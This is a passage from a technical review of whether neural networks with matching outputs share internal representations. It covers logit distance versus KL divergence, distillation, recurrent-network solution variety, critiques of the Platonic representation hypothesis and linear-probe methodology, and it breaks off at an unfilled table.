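Their proof builds the second model by permuting the first model's labels. In a small version with five labels, the first model's unembeddings have length ρ and are spaced 72° apart in a plane, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Each input's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the unembedding of its correct label. The second model is identical except that its labels go around the circle in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

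Both models give the correct label the same probability on every input, so their accuracy and log-likelihood are identical. Their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels. For an input of class 1, the most probable wrong labels are 2 and 5 in the first model but 3 and 4 in the second. If the classes are equally common, no linear function of one model's embeddings explains any of the variance in the other's.

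Lengthening the unembeddings makes both models more confident without moving the embeddings. At ρ = 3, the correct label gets a probability of 79% and the KL divergence is 0.65. At ρ = 18, the correct label gets 99.999% and the divergence is 0.00016.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind and measured the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings. This score is 1 when one set of embeddings is an invertible linear function of the other and 0 when the two sets have no linear relation.

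| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence can vanish like this because it weights each label by its probability. For example, two models might agree about a photograph of a cat except on two labels. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other swaps these numbers. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, but it changes each label's log-probability by about 6.9. The proof of the theorem reconstructs the embedding from log ratios without weighting them by probability, so an error of 6.9 counts in full however improbable the label is.

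The same gap affects the scores people use to judge models. Nielsen and colleagues show that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect log-likelihood while their embeddings stay far from linearly related. They point out that language models are often in a similar position, because in most contexts all but a few tokens have negligible probability.

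### What trained networks do

Nobody trains networks by permuting their labels, so the construction doesn't show whether training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them by training a ResNet-18 repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each run, the images of a class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were always neighbours, but others changed places between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

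This pair is weak evidence that training finds models with nearly equal predictions and unrelated embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues had restricted the embeddings to two dimensions, so ten classes had to share a plane and each could have only a few neighbours. The KL divergence between the two networks was also large, at about 1.1, which means that a label drawn from one network's predictions typically got only about a third as much probability from the other. The pair does show that networks with similar scores can make different predictions, and so compute different functions.

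Other experiments suggest that such differences may be smaller in larger networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with 20 random seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. Wider networks had more similar embeddings. Their predictions were also closer, as measured by a new distance that compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels without weighting by probability.

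Unlike a small KL divergence, a small value of this distance guarantees that two models have similar representations, provided some further conditions hold. If the models are within ε of each other, a measure of dissimilarity between their representations, ranging from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25. The CIFAR-10 pair were about 1.55 apart, so the bound does not limit how dissimilar their representations could be.

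### The logit distance

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaced this measure with a simpler one. A logit is the number f(x)·g(y) that enters the softmax, here shifted so that each input's logits average zero over the labels. The squared logit distance d² is the sum over labels of the squared differences between two models' logits, averaged over inputs. Every label has the same weight, whether its probability is 0.9 or one in a billion.

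A small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

The logits of a model with m-dimensional embeddings vary in only m directions, and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. If μ is small, a slight difference between two models' logits can change that direction completely, so the guarantee is weak.

In the five-label example with ρ = 18, m is 2 and μ is 405. Any model whose squared distance from the first model is at most 81 must have a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.9 with it. The permuted model's squared distance is 1,620, compared with 45 at ρ = 3. As ρ increased, the logits therefore moved apart while the KL divergence fell towards zero.

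A small KL divergence can limit the logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every label always gets at least τ, then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1 in 50,000, and the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.0001 would still allow a squared logit distance of about 2,300. A better proof could not tighten the bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that its dependence on τ is close to the best possible.

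### Concepts lost in distillation

The choice of distance matters in practice for distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence between their output distributions. The student may match the teacher's outputs without learning its internal representation.

To test this, Nielsen and colleagues used SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in 33 classes. Each image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. They trained teachers with ten-dimensional embeddings from which a linear classifier could recover both the class and the attribute. They then trained some students to minimise KL divergence and others to match the teacher's logits. Finally, they tested how well a linear probe could recover the attribute from each student's embeddings. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

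| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student has the highest class accuracy in the table, but it has lost nearly all of the attribute information that a linear probe could read from its teacher. It makes sense that the logit students kept so much of this information. The 33 classes are more than enough for ten dimensions, so if the diversity condition holds, anything linearly recoverable from the teacher's embeddings also affects its logits. Nielsen and colleagues prove a version of this: the smaller the logit distance, the better some linear probe on the student can recover any concept that is linearly encoded in the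 teacher.

However, the experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of KL divergence. On SUB, the students trained on logits ended up with a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the loss may therefore come from how well each objective trains the students, rather than from how much their representations can differ when the divergence is tiny.

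The results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, show a similar but smaller effect. Teachers were right 54% of the time and all the students 48% to 49%, while the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for KL students and about 0.77 for logit students. One drawback of matching logits is that the teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may be noise, which the student then learns. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models, which are the models most likely to meet the theorem's conditions.

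### What an accurate forecast constrains

Models that forecast continuous quantities have no softmax, but accurate forecasts still place some limits on their internal states. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2026) works out these limits for models of a moving car. In these models, an encoder turns half a second of recorded signals into a latent state of 64 numbers. A predictor then forecasts the encoding of the signals up to a second ahead, using this state and, in most versions, the upcoming steering, throttle and brake commands.

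Suppose the forecast error never exceeds ε and the predictor never enlarges the distance between two latent states by more than a factor of L. If two situations lead to future encodings that differ by Δ under the same commands, their latent states must be at least (Δ − 2ε)/L apart. Otherwise, the two forecasts would be too close together for both to be within ε of the true encodings. For example, with L = 2, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the distance must be at least 0.4.

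The guarantee covers only situations with different futures. If two situations have the same future under every command in the data, the encoder can merge them or keep them apart, and the forecasts will be equally good. The guarantee also requires a limit on the worst error, which is a stronger condition than a low average error on a test set. In the trained models, even with the worst 5% of errors left out, the allowance 2ε/L was three to six times the typical distance between neighbouring latent states, so we can conclude little from the guarantee about similar situations.

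A small forecast error does not limit how the forecast responds to a change in the commands. Spotorno and colleagues illustrate this with the function sin(n²x)/n. For n = 100, it stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope at x = 0 is 100. Adding a function like this to a good predictor would barely change its error, but would make it useless to a controller that needs to know whether a little more steering would help.

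They tested for this problem in a commercial driving simulator, where they could repeat the same moment with slightly different commands. The models' forecasts responded to changes in future commands only about a third to a half as strongly as the simulated car did, and often in the wrong direction. The forecasts responded five to nine times too strongly to changes in past commands. When they used two versions of the model to choose among nearby commands, the results were worse than keeping the original commands. On a scale from 0 for the best available choice to 1 for the worst, the two versions averaged 0.55 and 0.58, while keeping the original commands averaged 0.19.

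These models were not very accurate. One second ahead, only 30 of the 90 did better than assuming that the car's position, speed and other measured outputs would stay the same. But a separate network trained directly to forecast those outputs reached an R² of 0.985 and still got the size of the responses wrong, although it was much better on their direction. The problem is probably partly that commands in ordinary driving depend on what the car is doing, so a model can forecast well without learning what effect the commands have.

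The latent states did retain the physical quantities that matter to a controller. Nonlinear readouts recovered them with a median R² of about 0.97. An encoder with random, untrained weights did slightly better, at 0.98 to 0.99, because the quantities were already among the input signals. The high R² is therefore not evidence that predictive training preserved them.

### Earlier layers

The softmax theorems apply only to the last hidden layer. Their proofs depend on the logits being linear in the embedding, which makes each log ratio a linear function of the embedding. Earlier layers affect the logits through further nonlinear steps, which can discard information, so two language models with identical outputs and last hidden layers could still differ in earlier layers. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described results for intermediate layers as an open problem.

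Some results showing that matching predictions fix the representation have since appeared, under stronger assumptions. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which two ReLU networks of the same architecture that compute the same function must have the same hidden units in every layer, apart from their order and positive rescaling. This is compatible with the earlier examples in which extra units changed a ReLU network's similarity matrix but not its function, because those examples used wider networks and the conditions exclude idle units. But the result applies only when both networks compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks do not.

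Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for intermediate layers that allows some slack. They consider models whose final outputs, or last-layer representations, already agree. If the steps from an earlier layer to that point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the two models' activity in the earlier layer matches, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within

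ε = c√(2L + L²) × Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the representation, the largest distance between any two activity patterns, and c depends on the number of dimensions. For three dimensions, c is about 18.8. If later layers distort distances by just 1%, ε comes to about 2.7 times the diameter, which is no constraint at all. To bring it down to a tenth of the diameter, the distortion would have to be below about 0.0015%.

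Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on distortion is hard to test in practice, though they argue that common training techniques push networks towards meeting it. Their theorem also requires the later layers to keep every pair of different activity patterns distinct. This assumption is reasonable for an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input. A classifier doesn't have to, so its middle layers may carry details of an image that the later layers discard.

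## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same representation

A network could often compute the same function with a different representation, but training may never produce that representation. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. Which good solution it reaches can depend on the starting weights, the architecture, the data, the difficulty of the task and any penalties the researchers add to the error.

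### Starting weights and architecture

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, studied the effect of starting weights in a recurrent network with two hidden units and four weights. In a recurrent network, hidden units feed their activity back to one another, so the activity changes over time. The activity began at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) ten time units later.

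They trained 10,000 copies from different random weights and found several kinds of solution. In one, the activity settles at a point near the target. In another, it follows a loop that passes near the target, and in a third it passes through the target and then fades to zero. All three do the task because the error depends on the activity at only one moment. Regions of high error separate some of these solutions in the space of possible weights. Gradient descent reduces the error in small steps and rarely crosses such regions, so the starting weights largely determine the kind of solution.

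Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. In some networks, the first pulse starts the activity along a path that ends in an output, and the second pulse moves it back to an earlier point on the same path. In others, the activity follows a different path for each interval, and the first path is almost a circle. Both methods work for the intervals used in training. With longer intervals, a network of the first kind produces its output before the second pulse arrives, while one of the second kind keeps cycling. To sort all 400 networks, they reduced each one to a small diagram of its states and the inputs that move it between them. Four diagrams accounted for 93% of the networks.

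The architecture changed which solutions were common. The most frequent solution among gated recurrent units, which have extra controls over how long they hold information, occurred in none of the 400 plain networks. Other solutions appeared in every architecture tested.

The variety also depended on the task. Networks trained to keep a running total of one of two input streams differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because the task requires a correct output at every moment. Their other three tasks require only one answer at the end, so the activity can vary more before then. More recently, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes similar variety in the internal structures of networks that learned to produce brain-like rhythms, although one feature, a relatively independent group of units behind the theta rhythm,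 largely persisted from run to run.

### What makes recurrent networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024) trained 3,400 networks to find out what controls this variety, which they call solution degeneracy. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks in each condition until the training error fell below a fixed threshold, then compared them in three ways.

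For behaviour, they took the spread of the networks' errors on trials or delays twice as long as in training. For weights, they measured the difference between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next hidden activity from its recent activity. They then rotated or reflected one network's rule to bring it as close as possible to the other's, and took the remaining difference as the distance. On average, the distance between two samples of activity from the same network was about a tenth of the distance between two separately trained networks.

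| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More hidden units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A harder task here means more channels, a longer delay or an additional output. Each demand rules out some ways of doing the task. For example, when networks that compared two pulses also had to report the size of the difference, they all had to track that size, and their dynamics became more alike.

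Feature learning is the extent to which training changes what the hidden units respond to. When it is weak, a network mostly uses the random features it started with, which differ between networks. When it is strong, networks learn features that suit the task, and these tend to be similar across networks. But the networks' weights also move further from their different starting points and end up further apart.

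Penalties on the weights make networks more alike by removing activity that the task does not need. Widening an ordinary network can weaken its feature learning, which makes networks less alike. When the strength of feature learning was held fixed, wider networks were more alike, as Nielsen and colleagues also found for small classifiers.

These results concern dynamics more than representations. Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' activity patterns by measuring how well linear combinations of one network's units match those of another. The same four factors had no uniform effect on this measure. They argue that a recurrent network computes through the way its activity changes, so networks with similar dynamics can still arrange their activity differently. Their study therefore supports the idea that harder tasks lead to similar computations, but not that they lead to similar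 representations.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) note that separately trained networks are so alike on many standard tasks that they give neuroscientists only one hypothesis about how a brain might do the task. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On each task, all 40 networks learned the same kind of solution. On two of the tasks, a linear map could predict one network's activity almost perfectly from another's.

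To find alternatives, they trained more networks with a penalty when the new network's activity linearly predicted the first network's. They applied the penalty only to activity that the readout ignores, because any network that does the task must carry the output. If they had instead penalised predicting the new network's activity from the first's, the new network could have copied the old solution and escaped the penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

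The alternative networks worked quite differently from ordinary ones. In one task, a network receives an angle and must report it after a delay. Ordinary networks hold each angle as a steady pattern of activity, and the patterns for all the angles form a ring. In the first alternative network, the pattern rotates throughout the delay, so a linear decoder must change over time to keep recovering the angle. In another task, a network must add up one of two input streams. A linear decoder could reliably identify the relevant stream from an ordinary network's activity, but only a nonlinear decoder could do so with similar accuracy for the first alternative.

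The alternatives usually scored somewhat worse under the training conditions, so performance may partly explain why training avoids them. But they sometimes did better under harder conditions, such as remembering an angle for a long time with heavy noise. Qian and Pehlevan attribute the agreement among ordinary networks mainly to a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favour solutions with few, simple patterns of activity.

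This study and Huang and colleagues' both used the task of remembering the latest signal on three channels. This study found near-perfect agreement between ordinary networks, while Huang and colleagues found measurable differences. The results are compatible because the studies used different measures. Linear prediction ignores any stretching of the activity, while the comparison of dynamics ignores only rotations and reflections. When Qian and Pehlevan compared dynamics on the adding task, ordinary networks differed somewhat according to the scale of their starting weights, but the alternatives differed from them much more.

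Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a brain solves the task the same way. Qian and Pehlevan cite a study by Pagan and colleagues (2025) in which a large population of networks, all trained on one decision task, covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

### One picture from two networks

Brains and artificial networks learn in different ways, so it matters whether different learning processes can produce different representations of the same function. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output across its whole range of inputs. One can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

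The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the software made the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the first network in standard layers without altering its computation. To make the second network, they started from the same layered architecture with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked the same.

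The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetric patterns appear in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units show an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

This difference affects what happens when someone changes a weight. Suppose a unit computes 2exp(−x²) − 1, where x is the horizontal position relative to the centre of the picture. Its value is the same at x and −x, so every later unit that depends on x only through this one is symmetric too. Changing a later weight then alters both halves of the picture in the same way. If a network instead builds the two halves from separate pieces, they match only because the weights have exactly the right values, and changing one weight can make them differ.

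Kumar and colleagues varied the weights one at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the skull's mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changes to the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations.

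Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one when viewed in different coordinates, since networks A and B, which both add two inputs, are one representation in two coordinate systems. They redrew the hidden activity along its directions of greatest variance, which made it only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights along random directions, which does not favour any coordinate system, and the evolved skull again changed in meaningful ways while the trained one did not. Networks made only of ReLU units had the same disorder.

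The evidence is limited to three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the researchers judged by eye how orderly the representations were. The networks also differed in more than their training algorithm. The evolved ones began small and grew, and people chose their ancestors without aiming for a skull. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, long before anything skull-like, and later pictures inherited it. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley (2011), the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when given a fixed picture as its target. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

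It is also unclear whether a result about single pictures carries over to large models. Using a single rule for both halves of a skull doesn't improve accuracy when a network learns only one skull, but such a rule might be much easier to learn than separate treatment of each half when there are a million skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and propose testing it by training on increasing numbers of skulls. They also mention that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or separate procedures that cover more cases, and we cannot determine which from its answers alone. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to persist where examples are scarce, as at the frontiers of knowledge, but have not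 tested this in large models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from large models trained on varied data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this even of models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, because both depend on the same world.

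"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why separately trained models might arrive at the same representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger models can reach a wider range of solutions, so two of them are more likely to find the same good one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which further narrows the range they are likely to find.

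Huh and colleagues mainly measured how much two models' nearest neighbours overlap. For each input, they found the k inputs with the most similar activity patterns in each model, then calculated what fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs, so two models that share four neighbours out of ten on average score 0.4. When they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. However, the highest scores were only about 0.16, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether to call this strong agreement.

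Models can also learn similar representations when they are trained to predict different things about the same kind of image. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used computer-generated images of objects to train some networks to estimate spatial properties, such as an object's position or pose, and others to name its category. The networks' representations were very similar, though not identical, especially in the early and middle layers. Part of the reason was that the images also varied in properties that the networks were not trained to predict. A network that must recognise an object in any position has to handle changes in position, and so may come to represent position.

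### Chance similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the apparent convergence between large models comes from the way researchers measure it. One problem is that wide layers can inflate centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that scores how closely two models' similarity matrices match, from 0 to 1. When a layer has many more units than there are test inputs, random activity patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another. The similarity matrix then has large values on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. Any two matrices of this form look alike, so CKA can be high even if the models have nothing in common.

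For two unrelated sets of normally distributed random numbers, each with n inputs and d units, the expected score is about d/(n + d). This is 0.17 when there are a fifth as many units as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Gröger and colleagues repeated tests from Huh and colleagues that used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, with ratios of units to inputs from 0.19 to 8. Neighbour overlap is much less affected by this problem. However wide they are, two unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of each input's k nearest neighbours, which is about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

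A second problem is that deeper models can look more similar by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They used the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as a threshold, then rescaled each original score so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. With a threshold of 0.89, for example, an original score of 0.92 becomes about 0.27.

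Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA similarity scores and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance, which compares activity patterns after the best rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap.

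Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are close together, but not about how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. If two models agreed on all distances, they would also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not follow. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies that distances should agree, while the hypothesis's main measure tests only neighbours.

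### Neighbours, distances and the choice of inputs

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes two questions. Neighbour overlap uses small groups of inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all the inputs at once and depends on exact similarities. When the two measures disagree, either difference could be the cause.

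They therefore added a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After the same correction for chance, this score, like neighbour overlap, tended to rise with the models' capability. Both scores fell, and their upward trends flattened, when the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to agree. In their view, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on distances.

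This is a useful correction, but comparing trees still partly measures neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. Two models' trees could therefore share many links but differ in how they connect distant groups of inputs.

The requirement on lengths can also be very strict. You et al. multiply each shared link by exp(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its value at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. A score near zero at the stricter setting means the distances do not match closely, but they could still be strongly correlated.

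Whether two models' representations appear to match also depends on the test inputs. Network A has hidden units x₁ and x₂, while network D has their sum and a tenth of their difference. For the inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2), the nearest neighbour of (3, 1) is (3, 2) in A but (1, 3) in D. If all the test inputs have x₁ = x₂, however, the difference is always zero and every input has the same neighbours in both networks. Differences can also go unnoticed when the test inputs are a varied collection of pictures. Two models may both place photographs of dogs near other dogs but differ in which dogs they place closest together, and detecting this would require a collection with many pictures of dogs.

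Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same models depending on how they compare them. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions. A claim that two models have converged is therefore incomplete without the inputs and measure used to compare them.

Held-out accuracy alone does not explain why models converge when they do. Huang and colleagues' networks reached about the same error on a given task, but the similarity of their dynamics varied with width, penalties and the strength of feature learning. Large models may well agree on many relations between inputs because they share much of their data, architecture and training biases. Anyone who wants to rely on that agreement for a particular pair of models and a particular variable still has to measure it.

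## Linear probes: what can be read out, and whether the model uses it

The most common way to test whether a model's hidden activations carry a particular variable is to train a linear probe on them. The variable can be anything the researcher knows about each input, such as an object's position in a picture or a word's part of speech, whether or not the model outputs it.

### The procedure

A researcher freezes the model, so that training the probe cannot change it, and chooses a layer. They run the model on a collection of inputs and record the layer's activity h for each one, along with the value z of the chosen variable. On part of this data, they find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

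average of (z − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term is a regularisation penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting. Researchers usually choose its strength, λ, by trying several values on examples set aside from training. For categories, such as parts of speech, they fit a linear classifier instead. They score the probe on new inputs with R² or accuracy.

A probe's test inputs should differ from its training inputs in whatever way the claim requires. In one test, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out a whole type of scenario at a time, so a probe that had only learned to recognise familiar kinds of story would fail.

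A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the hidden units. The next layer of a network usually starts with the same operation, so it could directly use whatever a linear probe recovers. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, can also recover variables that the activity carries in a less direct form. In network A, whose hidden units are x₁ and x₂, a linear probe for the product x₁x₂ has an R² of 0, while a probe that can multiply recovers the product perfectly, but only by doing the multiplication itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's success would then be no evidence of how the model arranges that information.

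### Decoding x₁ from the four networks

Networks A to D all compute x₁ + x₂, so they get the same score on any test set. Suppose we probe each one for x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

Without noise, R² is 1 for A, B and D, because x₁ is a weighted sum of their hidden units. It is the first unit in A, half the sum of the units in B, and half the first unit plus five times the second in D. C carries only x₁ + x₂, so the probe's best estimate of x₁ is half that sum. The error, (x₁ − x₂)/2, has variance 0.5, so R² is 0.5. If both inputs have the same distribution, half the sum is the best possible estimate, so a more powerful probe can't do better.

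Now add independent noise of variance 0.01 to each hidden unit. The two units of each network are uncorrelated, so each contributes separately to the best linear prediction:

R² = Σ cov(x₁, hᵢ)² / var(hᵢ)

The noise adds 0.01 to each variance and leaves the covariances alone.

| Network | Hidden units | First unit's contribution | Second unit's contribution | R² for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | 1/1.01 | 0 | 0.990 |
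| B | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 1/2.01 | 1/2.01 | 0.995 |
| C | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | 1/2.01 | 0 | 0.498 |
| D | (x₁ + x₂, 0.1(x₁ − x₂)) | 1/2.01 | 0.01/0.03 | 0.831 |

D's second unit has a variance of only 0.02, so a third of what the probe receives from it is noise. Regularisation can lower R² for D even without noise, because the probe needs a weight of 5 on that unit and the penalty shrinks large weights. With λ = 0.01, R² falls to 0.94 for D but stays above 0.999 for A.

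The probe therefore distinguishes C and D from the other two. But a score far above zero does not show that a model represents x₁ separately, because the probe gets an R² of 0.5 on C, which has no representation of x₁ apart from the sum.

### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about how simple probes should be, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts. It cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) of a probe's average loss, measured as cross-entropy:

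loss = uncertainty about the label − information in the representation + the probe's own shortfall

A simple probe may have a high loss because the information is missing or because the probe can't extract it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. It shows only that that kind of probe could not recover it at that layer.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* derives a preference for linear probes from the fact that equivalent models can use different coordinates. A probe limited to one hidden unit recovers x₁ from A but not from B, although the two differ only in coordinates. A good family of probes should keep working after any invertible linear change or shift of coordinates. If the family must also be a finite-dimensional space of functions, which limits its capacity, the only candidates are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree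 1, and probes of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of hidden units. On a task that tests agreement between words in different positions, a restricted kind of degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one.

This is a good argument for polynomials but does not rule out small neural networks as probes. A network probe of fixed width also keeps working after a change of coordinates. The theorem excludes it only because adding two such networks generally gives a wider one, so these networks do not form the required kind of space.

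One can also avoid fitting a probe. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) uses 256 random directions in a model's hidden activity, which stay fixed throughout training. A fitted probe may improve during training partly because it has adapted to the representation, whereas a fixed direction can become more informative only if the representation changes. In networks A and B, a random direction explains half the variance of x₁ − x₂ on average. In D it explains about 9%, although a fitted probe can recover x₁ − x₂ perfectly when there is no noise.

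They used these fixed directions to test whether hidden activity indicates which inputs the finished model will get wrong. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average R² for predicting these errors rose from 0.028 to 0.064 over training. Both values are small, as expected for single random directions. The measures also rose in a network that fills in missing parts of images, but stayed near their starting level in an image classifier. Comparisons with fitted linear probes showed that the information a probe can recover may change differently during training from the information a fixed direction picks up.

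### Controls

A high probe score can have several causes besides the model's training, so researchers compare it with baselines.

Much of a probe's accuracy can come from the network's architecture, since even random weights preserve much of the information in the input. Researchers measure this by probing an untrained copy of the network. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) did this with ELMo, an early language model, by randomising the weights above its word layer. A probe for parts of speech was right 97.8% of the time on the trained network and 95.7% on the randomised one, so training accounted for only about two points. In the car models that Spotorno and colleagues studied, the untrained encoder did slightly better than the trained ones.

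A variable may also be easy to predict from the input alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* therefore includes a classifier that receives only the words of each scenario. If this classifier matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has computed the variable.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. They took the 45 part-of-speech tags used for English text and assigned one at random to each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these random tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

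| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
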